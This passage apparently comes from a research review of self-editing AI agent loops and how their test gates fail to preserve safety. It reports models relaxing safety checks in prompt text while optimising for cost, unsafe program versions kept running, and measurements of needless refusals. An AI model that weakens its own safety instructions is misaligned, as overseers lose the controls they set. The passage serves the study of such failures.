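The usual rule of keeping the incumbent when no candidate passes can also be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found 14 cases in which the incumbent and both proposed replacements failed the tests. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, and returning to the original program restored safety. The strict default described earlier therefore needs an exception for when the incumbent fails. The loop should then switch to an older version that passes the current tests, or stop until one is available.

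The starting point for repairs also mattered. Six rounds of editing the current version left 14 of 42 failed programs unsafe, while editing the original version of the same programs left only one. The difference varied with the model that wrote the edits and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

Loops could be safe and still keep some of the savings. Those that used the full tests throughout, or returned to an older version that still passed, ended with fully correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of testing. However, returning to an older version only prevents future failures. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can't undo actions the agent has already taken.

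### How far this applies to refusals

So et al. and Zhang et al. measured unsafe actions, not refusals. The masking problem probably applies to refusals as well, because developers train models to refuse many harmful requests even when the prompt doesn't tell them to. A rule in the prompt may then look useless until the operator switches to a model that needs it. Similarly, when So et al. removed safety instructions from other test environments, strong models still avoided the harms.

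Their loops also don't show how often masked erosion happens in practice, because most of the deletions were planted and only 18 of the 411 loops let a model rewrite the text freely. In those 18, seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check, but the model had instructions to make the prompt cheaper. Before running its tests, the team registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held and 49 failed. The failure of an early prediction about selection in AppWorld led the team to the explanation based on drift.

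*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes safety losses in several kinds of self-editing system. According to the survey, it is an open question whether a loop can preserve safety over many cycles without human input.

Khan and colleagues used a gate that checked both unsafe responses and needless refusals, which is rare. Their loop ran for seven rounds and accepted two changes, both meant to reduce needless refusals. One cut the rate of needless refusals from 33.3% to 26.7% without changing the measured rate of unsafe responses. The other reduced unsafe responses from 1.1% to zero, but on about 90 items the difference was one response. The gate rejected two other clauses because unsafe responses would have risen to 2.2% and 3.3%, or two and three responses. A separate check blocked four proposed clauses before any scoring because their wording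 weakened safety.
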